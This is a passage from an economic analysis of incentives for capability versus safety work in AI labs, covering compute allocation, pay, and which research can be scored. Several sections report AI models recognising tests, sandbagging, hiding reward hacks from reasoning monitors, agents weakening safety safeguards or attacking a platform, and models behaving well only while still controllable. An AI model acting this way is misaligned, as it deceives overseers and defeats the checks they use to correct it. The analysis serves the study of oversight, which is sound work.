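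If the same person does both tasks, k should be well above zero, because time spent on the benchmark is time not spent on the transcripts. It need not be close to 1, though, and it is zero if separate teams do the tasks. In Corneo and Rob's model, an hour of either task is equally tiring, but only part of the lost effort moves to the other task, because workers enjoy each further hour of cooperation less than the one before. Their equations imply that this share is large when tiredness rises quickly with total hours and enjoyment of the unmeasured task fades slowly. So k may be high for a researcher who could happily read transcripts for weeks, and low for one who gets bored within days.

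Computing power, or compute, is the other shared resource, and no individual researcher controls it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Chips that stop training a stronger model could therefore run safety experiments, which suggests a high k, but they could also serve paying customers, much as a researcher's freed hours can go to her family.

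The amounts involved needn't be large. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic put safety work at about 6 per cent of its research compute during one week, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Moving roughly a sixteenth of the remaining research compute to safety would therefore double safety's share. The figure isn't an estimate of k, because k describes how one kind of work changes when the other does, and the figure covers only one period. It probably also understates the effort on safety. Anthropic pointed out that safety research doesn't usually need as much compute as training frontier models, according to a Chinese news report on the same figures, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

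Extra hours may achieve less than they seem to if compute does not also increase. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so each input limits what the other can do. If safety research followed the same formula, which is only a guess, raising safety effort from 0.33 to 0.87 would increase results by about 70 per cent with no more compute, and by about 160 per cent if compute rose in proportion.

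Compute is also becoming more important relative to staff hours. According to the IT之家 report, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. AI agents receive no bonuses and give up no free time to work, so the more research they do, the less a lab's mix of work depends on how its staff respond to pay and the more it depends on how managers divide the compute. The multitask argument about salaries then applies mainly to the managers.

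Some safety research also improves the product, and this can cancel the shift or reverse it. Suppose each unit of safety work adds s units to the score, so that x = t₁ + s·t₂ plus noise. Safety work then earns her sα per unit, and her second equation becomes t₂ + k·t₁ = m₂ + sα. Solving again, the share of lost capability effort that moves to safety is

(k − s) / (1 − k·s)

With k at 0.5 and s at zero, the share is 0.5, as before. If s is also 0.5, the share is zero, so cutting α from 1 to 0.2 leaves safety effort at 1 unit. If s is 0.8, the share is −0.5, and weaker rewards reduce safety work because part of the bonus had been paying for it.

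Such overlap does exist. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects safer designs to perform somewhat worse, but allows that developers might sometimes find a design that improves both safety and performance. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests that researchers who propose a safety method test whether it also raises standard measures of general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images. This test amounts to estimating s. The paper's example of a field where safety can improve with little effect on capability is anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs unlike anything a system has seen before.

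This matters less for the claim than it might seem, because the claim concerns safety work with an s near zero. Work with a high s shows up in a score, so it is partly measured already. Weaker rewards might shift safety research away from methods that improve products and toward questions like the odd transcripts. Someone who counted all safety research together could miss that shift.

The closest published parameter to k is the "safety tax" θ in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which can be positive, zero or negative. A high θ means that an AI system becomes harder to make safe as its performance increases. But θ describes the technology, so it belongs with the benefit B rather than the researcher's cost C. A lab could face a high safety tax while employing people who move easily between the two kinds of work, or the reverse. The safety tax is also a model parameter with no estimate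 of its value.

### More safety work, or less capability work for each unit of safety

In every row of the table, the ratio of safety effort to capability effort rises, even when k is −0.3 and safety effort falls. With this cost function, cutting α raises t₂/t₁ for every permitted k, as long as she does some of both tasks. The earlier example, in which safety's share of the week rose only because the week got shorter, fits this pattern.

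The ratio of safety work to capability work can still matter, even when the amount of safety work doesn't rise. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by Joe Carlsmith in which a developer is safe as long as its "safety range", the level of capability it knows how to handle, stays above the capability it has built. Safety research raises the safety range, but a developer can also become safer just by slowing its capability research. In the row with k at zero, the lab does no more safety work than the private lab, but it does 1.43 units of safety work for each unit of capability work, compared with 0.67 at the private lab.

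Gan's allocation model gives a rough comparison of the two effects. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over this period and reduces the danger at every later stage. In the baseline, safety compute taken from capability research removes 25 per cent more danger than the same amount taken from customers. The difference is the value of delaying capability progress, so a point of compute taken from capability research and left idle would be worth about a quarter as much as a point added to safety. These figures come from an illustrative scenario with an assumed 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and I would not rely on the exact fraction.

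Delay is valuable because of what people learn in the meantime. Gan shows that if safety research teaches nothing and merely using a powerful system carries some danger, slowing down makes a catastrophe more likely, because the lab spends longer at each dangerous level. A government lab whose staff went home early and did no safety work, as in the last row at any α above 0.3, would come close to that case unless people elsewhere were learning about safety.

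The analysis so far assumes that the government lab is alone at the frontier. If rivals are ahead, they determine the level of capability the world has to cope with, and slowing the government lab hardly changes it. The lab's total safety work then matters more than its ratio, provided that it shares the results. In the row with k at −0.3, the ratio rises from 0.81 to 1.21, which looks like an improvement if the government lab is the only developer. But its safety work falls from 1.59 units to 1.33, which is a loss if it is one of several developers and the others carry on as before.

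When one lab slows down, its rivals may change their pace too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that race for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each keeps its safety share at 5 per cent of compute. A common rule that slowed all three would stretch the same period from 18 months to 69 and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent, without raising that share. If only one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. If one of the three labs slows only slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have anyway, and speed up if it is worth less.

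Extra safety knowledge has a similar problem. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive for every lab in Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept to the same speed. But they would respond by racing faster, so it would fall only to 66 per cent. The extra speed would cancel about a quarter of the benefit. A government lab that published excellent safety research might have a similar effect, though the remaining benefit would still be worth having.

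A rival can also react only to what it can see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of firms racing under a shared risk, assumes that firms see each other's capabilities only after a delay. According to Gan's summary, one of its findings is that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. A rival might not believe that a government lab had slowed down, especially if the lab was secretive.

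Falling behind may also lead the government lab to do less safety work. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and found that being behind pushed players towards the unsafe choice. Forethought argues that the bigger the United States' lead over China, the more easily it can slow down later, so a project that loses its lead also loses some of its room for caution. A two-player game is weak evidence about a national laboratory. But if directors behave like the players, a pay scale that slows capability work could lead them to ask for less safety work, and staff on a fixed wage would be the most likely to go along with it.

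## Which AI lab work can be measured

Managers in a real lab can score a good deal of safety work, and they struggle to score some capability work. So far, this report has simplified by treating capability work as measured and hard-to-measure safety work as unmeasured. The simplification affects the claim about government labs, because weaker rewards can reduce any safety work that managers score.

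### Sorting a lab's tasks

To base someone's pay on a result, a lab needs a score that tracks the value of the work fairly closely and is available before the lab sets the pay. It also needs a judge it trusts, such as a manager, an outside tester or an AI system. The table roughly sorts typical tasks.

| Task | Possible score | How soon | Who judges | How well the score tracks value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
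| Raising a benchmark score | Test result | Hours or days | Anyone with the test | Well, until most models get nearly full marks |
| Improving a product | Revenue, usage | Weeks or months | Customers | Well, but many teams share the credit |
| Watching a training run for faults | Faults caught | Hours or days | Engineers, AI graders | Well |
| Choosing which research ideas to pursue | Later results | Months or years | Senior researchers | Poorly, because luck matters so much |
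| Making a model refuse harmful requests | Share refused | Hours or days | Staff, outside testers | Fairly well, for known attacks |
| Fixing a known security bug | Whether the attack still works | Days | Engineers | Well |
| Finding out whether a model hides bad behaviour | Bad behaviour in tests | Days or weeks | Safety researchers | Poorly, if the model can recognise a test |
| Preventing a rare disaster | No disaster | Years, or never | Nobody | Hardly at all |

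OpenAI now measures its research work in detail. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, tracks how much researchers use AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), how many lines of code they change and how many experiments they run. OpenAI also estimates how often agents finish a task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

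These scores are for agents, but a lab that can tell whether an agent finished a task can often tell whether a person did. The research group Epoch AI came closer to scoring people when it estimated engineers' effort on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For each of about 7,500 proposed code changes, Epoch had three AI models estimate the hours of work involved, took the median, and divided the hours among the people who had contributed. A manager could use a similar method to pay programmers by estimated output, but the programmers would soon learn what raises the estimates.

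Even so, capability work isn't perfectly measurable. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* warned that counts of code are easy to gather but hard to interpret, because nobody is sure how they relate to research progress. The rise in completion rates is also hard to interpret, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* points out that models quickly reach the top of many benchmarks, and that their effect on the world often lags behind their scores. The abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

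Deciding what to work on is probably the hardest capability task to measure. A researcher may spend six months on a new training method that fails, and her manager may not know whether she chose badly or was unlucky. Strong rewards for benchmark scores could therefore draw effort away from exploratory capability research as well as from safety. If a government lab weakened those rewards, some of the freed effort might go to exploratory capability research. The claim's substitution rate k covers only the effort that moves to safety, so it could be well below the overall rate at which people move from measured to unmeasured work.

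Much safety work can be measured. A lab can send a model thousands of harmful requests and count how many it refuses, then send harmless ones that look similar and count how many it wrongly refuses. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers tests of how well the model's safeguards resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around them) and how often the model cheats on its tasks. An engineer who closes a security hole can show that the old attack no longer works.

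Counting such work can still mislead. A bonus for each bug fixed would favour ten easy bugs over one difficult one, and a bonus for each evaluation run would reward people for running tests whose results they already know. But these are ordinary problems of performance pay, and a manager can reduce them by looking at what people did. The problem is harder when even a well-informed manager can't tell whether the work succeeded.

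### When success looks like nothing happening

Suppose a safety team's work cuts the annual chance of a serious accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance of a year without an accident is then 99 per cent if the team did its job and 98 per cent if it did nothing. A manager who initially thought the two cases equally likely would put the chance that the team had done its job at 50.3 per cent after one accident-free year, and at about 62 per cent after fifty. A pay scheme based on the absence of accidents cannot work on evidence this weak, however valuable the team's work was.

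Labs therefore rely on tests, as carmakers do. A carmaker crashes test cars, changes the design if the results are bad and can be fairly confident if they are good. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky gave an early explanation of why this approach may fail for AI. He thought that most capability research, and some safety research, worked in much the same way as car testing. For example, a lab that worries about toxic language can simply test for it. But he gave four reasons why the more serious safety questions might be different.

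In "AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure," Holden Karnofsky names one problem after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping operation. If a lab changes its training and then catches a model in fewer deceptions, the model may have become more honest, but it may also have become better at deceiving people or at judging when they would catch it. He names another problem after King Lear, who learned what two of his daughters thought of him only after he had given them his kingdom. A model might behave well while people can still modify it or switch it off, and differently once they can't, but no lab could safely give up that control to find out.

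The remaining two problems concern models that don't exist yet. Researchers who study weak models to understand strong ones may be like doctors who can experiment only on mice, because the weak models can't yet do the things that matter. If AI systems become far more capable than people, even good results from human-level systems may be a poor guide to how the more capable ones will behave. Karnofsky compared this to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials.

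As an example of the Armstrong problem, suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real situations, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It then misbehaves in 1 per cent of tests. One researcher finds the cause and halves the real rate to 5 per cent, which lowers the test result to 0.5 per cent. Another changes the training so that the model recognises 95 per cent of tests, which also lowers the test result to 0.5 per cent but leaves the real rate at 10 per cent. A lab that paid for lower test results would pay both researchers the same bonus, and if the second change was less work, it would get more changes of that kind.

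Some of what Karnofsky expected has since become a practical concern. METR (2026) warned that capable models may hold back on evaluations, and improved the automated monitors it uses to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance. Google's report also discusses models that recognise evaluations or underperform on purpose. In its recommendations, Anthropic wrote that its measurements of alignment focused on "relatively surface-level properties", which were good enough for chatbots but would not be for future systems in situations that nobody can anticipate. It asked, for example, what would make it reasonable to widely release a model that could do extremely harmful things but generally avoids them in the lab.

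Anthropic's example suggests that better tests would help only up to a point. They might catch a model that recognises obvious tests, and research on reading a model's internal workings might show whether it behaves well for the right reasons. Both would make some of this safety work measurable. But more capable models give labs more to check, so new hard-to-measure work could appear as today's becomes measurable.

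### Safety scores that improve while safety gets worse

In October 2026 Google described a training run that shows how a safety score can mislead. To estimate how training affected a model's reasoning, the working it writes out before it answers, Google compared how often the model mentioned reward hacking in its reasoning with how often it seemed to do it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results from Google's safety report. During training, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

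If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. About 11 of the first 100 were silent, compared with about 46 of the later 126, so silent hacking roughly quadrupled. Hacks that the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked the vocabulary would have reported a 61 per cent improvement, although hacking had increased by about a quarter.

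In a similar Google run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that training on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

The vocabulary count is a distorted measure of the kind that Baker analysed, since the model could improve it without hacking any less. Early in the run, a researcher could have discovered most of the hacks by reading the model's reasoning, but the training made that reasoning less informative. If a lab had tied its safety team's bonus to the count, the team would have had a financial reason to train models this way.

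A safety score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined many models' results on standard tests into a single capability score for each model, and found that many of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with it. A lab could therefore raise its score on such a benchmark by making its next model bigger, then present the capability gain as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

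Work that raises such a benchmark has a high s, in the notation of the previous section, so a lab that rewarded it would mostly be paying for capability. A benchmark that correlates closely with capability can still be useful, since a more capable model may really give fewer false answers. But it's a poor basis for a safety bonus, because staff would have raised the score anyway.

Anthropic's later recommendations identify a different problem with refusal tests. A jailbreak that gets a weak model to answer a dangerous question may produce nothing a criminal could use, while the same jailbreak on a stronger model might produce a working plan. Two models could therefore refuse equally often and still differ greatly in how much harm they make possible. Anthropic wanted benchmarks that measure realistic harm, though these take longer to build and more expert judgement to score. Google's small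 run also shows that some safety problems grow as training continues, so a lab can't assume that its safety scores will all improve together. A safety bonus based on their average could reward easy gains on one measure while another got worse.

### AI agents as workers with several tasks

AI agents now do much of the work in question, and economists have begun to model them as workers with several tasks. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* supposes that an agent divides a fixed budget of computation among several aspects of quality, and that its evaluation covers only some of them. Let w be how much the designer values an aspect and r the weight that the evaluation gives it. The agent behaves as if each aspect were worth

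λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it

(1 − λ)w if it does not

Here λ is how much the score drives the agent's behaviour. The rest comes from goals the agent has absorbed from its designer, which play the same role as a human researcher's intrinsic motivation. If extra computation brings the same diminishing returns on every aspect, the agent always spends too little of it on the aspects that nobody evaluates.

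Suppose a coding agent can spend computation on passing tests or on making the code safe to maintain, and the quality of each grows with the square root of the computation spent on it. The designer values both at 1, but the evaluation gives the tests a weight of 1 and ignores maintenance. The designer would prefer an even split. With λ at 0.5, the agent values the tests at 1 and maintenance at 0.5, and spends 80 per cent of its budget on the tests. If the weight on the tests fell from 1 to 0.2, their share would fall to 59 per cent, and all the freed computation would go to maintenance. The human researcher in the earlier model would have kept some of the freed effort for herself, but the agent uses its whole budget whatever the rewards are, so weakening the reward for the measured task works better on the agent than on the researcher.

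The paper also argues that evaluation falls behind as agents get more tools. Each tool adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that work together. If every pair matters, an agent with 5 tools has 15 aspects to check, and one with 20 tools has 210. A lab that could run two checks per tool would cover two-thirds of the aspects for the first agent and less than a fifth for the second. This calculation treats every aspect as equally important, though, and a lab could probably ignore most of the 190 pairs without much harm.

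A more serious problem is the paper's claim that a single overall score can guide an agent in only one direction, and so leaves almost everything else uncontrolled. One direction would be enough if the score accurately reflected everything the designer wanted, because the agent could raise it only by doing what the designer valued. Real scores are a problem because they leave things out or get them wrong. The paper proposes giving the same model more tools and checking whether the unscored parts of its work get worse, which would help show how much the theory explains.

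It adds a conjecture, only partly proved, that a sufficiently capable agent would spend part of its budget on making its work harder to evaluate. OpenAI has reported a somewhat similar incident, in which two of its internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. The conjecture gives one possible reason, but an agent could also remove a safeguard because it was in the way of a task.

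Market pressure might limit the problem. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents divide computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that only raises a proxy score. The agents care about both profit and the score. When they do less useful work, firms want fewer employees, wages fall and each remaining unit of useful work becomes more profitable, which discourages the agents from diverting more capacity. But diverting capacity also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm. That loss would reduce profits but not proxy scores, so the risk of it makes useful work less attractive to the agents.

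Pinter finds that when all firms check more, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which can partly offset the benefit of the extra checking. A small, coordinated shift of spending from new capacity to checking can still leave people better off. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, their central answers implied fairly little diversion. Those answers are weak evidence about real agents, but Pinter's model shows that a flawed score need not lead to uncontrolled diversion.

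*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), argues that AI rapidly lowers the cost of any work whose results can be measured, while the cost of verifying results falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and expertise. The "measurability gap" is the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify. A firm may profit from using unverified work because it keeps the gains while others bear some of the harm. In an AI lab, the gap would make capability work with a clear score cheaper relative to safety research that an expert has to read and judge.

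### Who allocates the computing power

AI agents don't cut their hours when rewards weaken, but they may still do less than their best. Anthropic's pilot risk report (2025) lists "Diffuse Sandbagging on Safety-Relevant R&D", in which a model does slightly worse work across many safety projects, among its pathways to catastrophic harm. Sandbagging would be hard to detect in hard-to-measure safety work, since a manager who can't score the work can't easily tell a weak effort from a difficult problem. But sandbagging needn't increase when a lab pays less for results, as a researcher's free time does.

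Sandbagging aside, the main resource to divide is computing power, and OpenAI has an unusually clear record of what happens when a lab restricts one use of it. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company required staff to run the model in more secure research environments. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. Judging by these figures, the other models had been using nearly three times as much computing as Astra, and the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

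If we treat the 85 per cent as a substitution rate, it's much higher than the 0.5 in the earlier researcher example. The figure covers one week at one company, and it sorts computing by model, not by purpose, so it doesn't show how much went to safety. OpenAI explained that researchers found other uses for computing they could no longer devote to Astra. If a government lab cut back on its largest models, most of the freed chips might similarly go to smaller ones.

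This fits the earlier point that agents give whoever allocates computing power more say in the choice between capability and safety, though that is an inference nobody appears to have tested. The shift seems likely to matter soon, because Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found that the value of the agents' work at list prices was growing rapidly. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

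Suppose two labs have the same staff and pay scales, but one director gives safety 5 per cent of the computing and the other gives it 20 per cent. The second lab's agents can do four times as much safety work without any change to researchers' bonuses. The directors also face a multitask problem. They can see within days whether extra computing improved a benchmark score, but they may never learn whether it helped prevent a disaster. A fixed salary would remove a financial reason to favour the benchmark, but a director would still have much better evidence that capability research was working.

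A lab can measure how much computing power safety research receives even when it can't score the results, so it can reserve a computing budget for that research. It can also measure staff time. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's estimate of the working weeks its researchers contributed to safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute rise among the research areas it tracked. The company linked the increase to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of a July incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That explanation doesn't involve any change in bonuses. But input measures can also be gamed, because a manager with a target to meet can relabel a project as safety research.

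Staff pay could still matter for the work that agents do badly. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and high-level planning is still a tiny part of what its agents produce. If agents take over most of the work that has a clear score, the remaining staff will spend more time on work that doesn't, such as choosing the next training method or studying odd transcripts. They would then have fewer measured tasks to draw them away from safety, but more unmeasured capability work would compete for the same hours.

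## How strongly private AI labs reward measurable output

Frontier AI companies pay their researchers extremely well, but high pay can come with weak incentives. A researcher on a flat $1 million a year has less reason to raise a benchmark score than one who earns $200,000 plus $20,000 for each point she adds. The claim's first premise, that private labs strongly reward measurable output, depends on how much a researcher would gain by raising the score slightly, but most of the available figures cover only how much researchers are paid.

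### What the labs pay

Anthropic has disclosed the most, because it filed to go public in October 2026 and updated the filing in November. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that the company spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter, or $106,920 per employee per month. Stock awards made up $1.1 billion of that, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. The rest, which covered salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, came to about $110,000 per employee for the quarter.

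These totals combine bonuses with salaries and do not show what employees had to do to earn a bonus. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's stock compensation rose by $1.9 billion from a year earlier and its cash compensation by $510 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Anthropic attributed both increases to hiring, so they add little information about how employees earn bonuses.

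Meta spent months in 2025 recruiting more than 50 AI researchers and engineers. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approached people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other labs, and some offers reached $100 million, CFO Dive reported. Meta's finance chief expected employee pay, particularly for AI talent, to be the second-largest cause of its rising costs in 2026, according to HR Dive. Less is public about pay at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they compete for the same people. Kabir puts total annual pay for the most sought-after specialists at companies such as Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in the seven figures.

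Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that packages for the best-known researchers have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, with favourable vesting schedules. A vesting schedule sets when an employee's shares become hers to keep. If the only condition is that she still works there, the package pays her for staying, and her contract would let her spend the whole period on the odd transcripts. Even then she might leave, as one researcher did a year after Meta recruited him or her with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

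Unvested shares do give her a strong reason not to get fired. Someone who would lose $20 million by leaving early will take care to meet her managers' minimum standard. If they can judge only her capability work, she has to do enough of it to keep her job, but she gains nothing from the package by doing more. She may also hesitate to do anything that annoys them, which could include safety work with unwelcome results.

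### What a researcher's shares reward

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its employees held about 1.8 billion options and 1.1 billion other share awards. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) values them at more than $270 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gives a total of $232 billion, which is closer to their value at the lower offer price. Because the options had an average exercise price of only $2.91, an option gained or lost almost as much as a share whenever the price moved.

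Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of about 5,300 employees each held more than $10 million in shares. The company closed the day worth $1.27 trillion, so an employee with $10 million in shares owned about 0.0008 per cent of it. If she spent a month on work that added $10 million to the company's value, her shares would rise by about $79. In the model's terms, her shares give her an α of about 0.000008 for each dollar of value she creates. A founder with $20 billion in shares would gain about $157,000 from the same work.

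Her shares matter much more when a decision affects the whole company's value. Suppose she finds a fault that delays a major release, and the share price falls by 1 per cent. She loses $100,000, more than a thousand times what she gained from the month of useful work. Few benchmark improvements could move the share price that much, but a serious safety finding might. Shares may therefore give her little incentive to do capability work but still discourage her from looking for the most expensive faults. They would reward her for preventing a scandal that would cost the company more than the delay, but not for preventing harm that fell entirely on other people.

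Anthropic's founders also have large stakes and control. According to Cameron, each founder is worth more than $20 billion. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders receives a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Other employees receive a special class of share with limited votes and no financial value, in addition to any ordinary shares and options they hold. The founders therefore have a strong financial interest in the company's growth and considerable control over how it divides its computing power.

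Private AI labs also find out quickly when capability work falls behind. Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 per cent in the third, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly blames a period when the company's models compared poorly with those of its rivals. Neglecting safety work, such as examining odd transcripts, would not have lowered any quarterly figure in the same way. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems learn to improve AI.

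This doesn't prove that the founders act on their financial interest. Another billion dollars may mean little to someone who already has twenty billion, and voting control protects the founders from shareholders who want faster growth. The company's charter also requires it to balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit. But the founders come closest of anyone at Anthropic to the strongly rewarded agent in the 1991 model, while an ordinary researcher bears little resemblance to that agent.

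A researcher's financial incentives may also weaken over time. Staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading, as Dina notes, and the more they sell, the less they depend on the company. A researcher with several million dollars in the bank can afford to work on whatever she thinks matters, so her intrinsic motivation (m₁ for capability work and m₂ for safety work) influences her choices more than her pay does. That helps safety only if m₂ is larger than m₁.

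### Reputation, computing power and release dates

Labs publish little about how they review and promote researchers, or whether they judge safety staff by different standards. The theory of career concerns, which Holmström set out in 1982, gives some idea of what to expect. In his model, nobody knows a manager's talent at first. Employers judge it from what she produces and set her later pay accordingly, so she has a reason to work hard even if her current wage is fixed.

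Suppose a researcher's visible output each year is the sum of her talent, her effort and luck, and that employers are initially as unsure about her talent as they are about her luck in any one year. After n years, each year's output has a weight of 1/(n + 1) in their estimate of her talent. If they pay a dollar a year for each unit of estimated talent, one extra unit of output in her first year brings her this much over the following five years:

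1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = $1.45

A bonus would need an α of 1.45 to have the same effect. In her eleventh year, when employers have ten years of results to go on, the same extra unit would bring her only 36 cents. Her hard work doesn't fool employers, because they expect it, but she would seem less talented without it. The theory therefore predicts strong incentives for young researchers, and AI has many young researchers.

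Career concerns reward only work that a future employer can see. A researcher who raises a benchmark score can mention it in an interview at another lab, but if she spends three months checking transcripts and finds nothing, she has little to show, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent her from describing even that. Safety researchers can also build a reputation, for instance by publishing a striking example of a model deceiving its testers, but this rewards finding faults that others will notice and does little for someone who checks carefully and finds none. In a small field, colleagues may know who is careful and recommend them.

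Meta's offers probably strengthened these incentives well beyond Meta. A company that pays $100 million for a researcher is usually paying for a reputation she has already earned, so the offer does little to influence what she does next. But it gives younger researchers at other labs more reason to build the same kind of record.

Similar pressures operate inside a lab. Anthropic and OpenAI have long given many of their researchers the same title, "member of technical staff", so getting ahead may mean leading a project or getting more computing power. A researcher whose last experiment raised a score has good evidence for requesting more chips, and any further results she gets with them support her next request. Someone studying model transcripts has a weaker case each time, even if her work matters more.

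Release dates can have the same effect. If a new model has to launch on Friday, its manager will notice an unfinished product feature, because the product won't work without it. But a safety investigation that stopped halfway looks much like one that finished and found nothing, so a team can meet the date by cutting the investigation short, even if no one has offered a bonus. If private labs do reward measurable output strongly, they probably reward ordinary researchers more through reputation, computing power and deadlines than through shares. The first premise may be right even though the usual evidence for it, the huge pay packages, is weak.

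### How competition for talent can make bonuses too strong

We can use the researcher's numbers to work out how large the distortion in Bénabou and Tirole's *Bonus Culture* might be. Suppose a talented researcher scores Δ more than an ordinary one for the same effort, and the labs can't tell the two apart.

If labs could tell which researchers were talented, they would offer talented and ordinary researchers the same incentive strength, α*, and reward talent with a higher salary. Without risk, the earlier formula gives α* = B₁ − kB₂. But when labs can't tell, ordinary applicants will claim to be talented so they get the higher salary. A lab can discourage them by moving some of the talented researcher's pay from salary to bonus, because an ordinary researcher expects to score Δ lower and so would earn αΔ less from the bonus.

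Competition leaves the labs with no profit on either contract, so each researcher receives all the surplus she creates. Let W(α) be the surplus from an ordinary researcher when the incentive strength is α. A talented researcher creates W(α) + B₁Δ. If an ordinary one took the contract meant for her, she would receive that amount minus the αΔ of bonus that she wouldn't earn. The labs raise α until she gains nothing by doing so:

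W(α*) − W(α) = (B₁ − α)Δ

The left-hand side is the surplus that the excessive bonus destroys. The right-hand side is the part of the talented researcher's extra pay that a pretender could still collect.

With k at 0.5 and both tasks worth 1 to the lab, α* is 0.5. If Δ is also 0.5, competition raises the talented researcher's α to about 0.84. If her motivation is 0.5 for capability work and 1 for safety work, as before, her capability effort rises from 0.67 to 1.12 and her safety effort falls from 0.67 to 0.44. Ordinary researchers keep the better-balanced contract, so the lost safety work is that of the lab's most talented people.

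If ordinary applicants are common enough, no lab can solve this problem alone. A lab that offered talented researchers a smaller bonus and a larger salary would also attract many ordinary ones and lose money on them. Every lab might prefer smaller bonuses across the industry but still refuse to cut its own first.

The model requires a bonus that depends on measured results, whereas the packages at Meta and elsewhere look more like very large salaries paid in shares. Labs may also have less need for bonuses to identify talent, because they can look at a candidate's papers and the AI models she has worked on. Competition would then raise pay without tying it more closely to results. Researchers would still need a visible record to get such an offer, so some of the pressure for measurable output would come earlier in their careers.

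Competition could even weaken bonuses if labs were trying to attract people who care about safety. At any given α, such people do less capability work when effort on safety leaves less for capability, so they gain less from a bonus and would prefer a higher salary. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers, which suggests that labs may need to attract such people. This is weak evidence, but it contradicts the assumption that talented people care only about pay and capability.

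### What departures and dismissals can show

Many safety researchers have left AI labs and criticised them publicly. Their accounts support the multitask argument only if they connect what a lab rewards with what its staff neglect. A disagreement over how dangerous AI is, or how fast a company should move, doesn't show that connection by itself.

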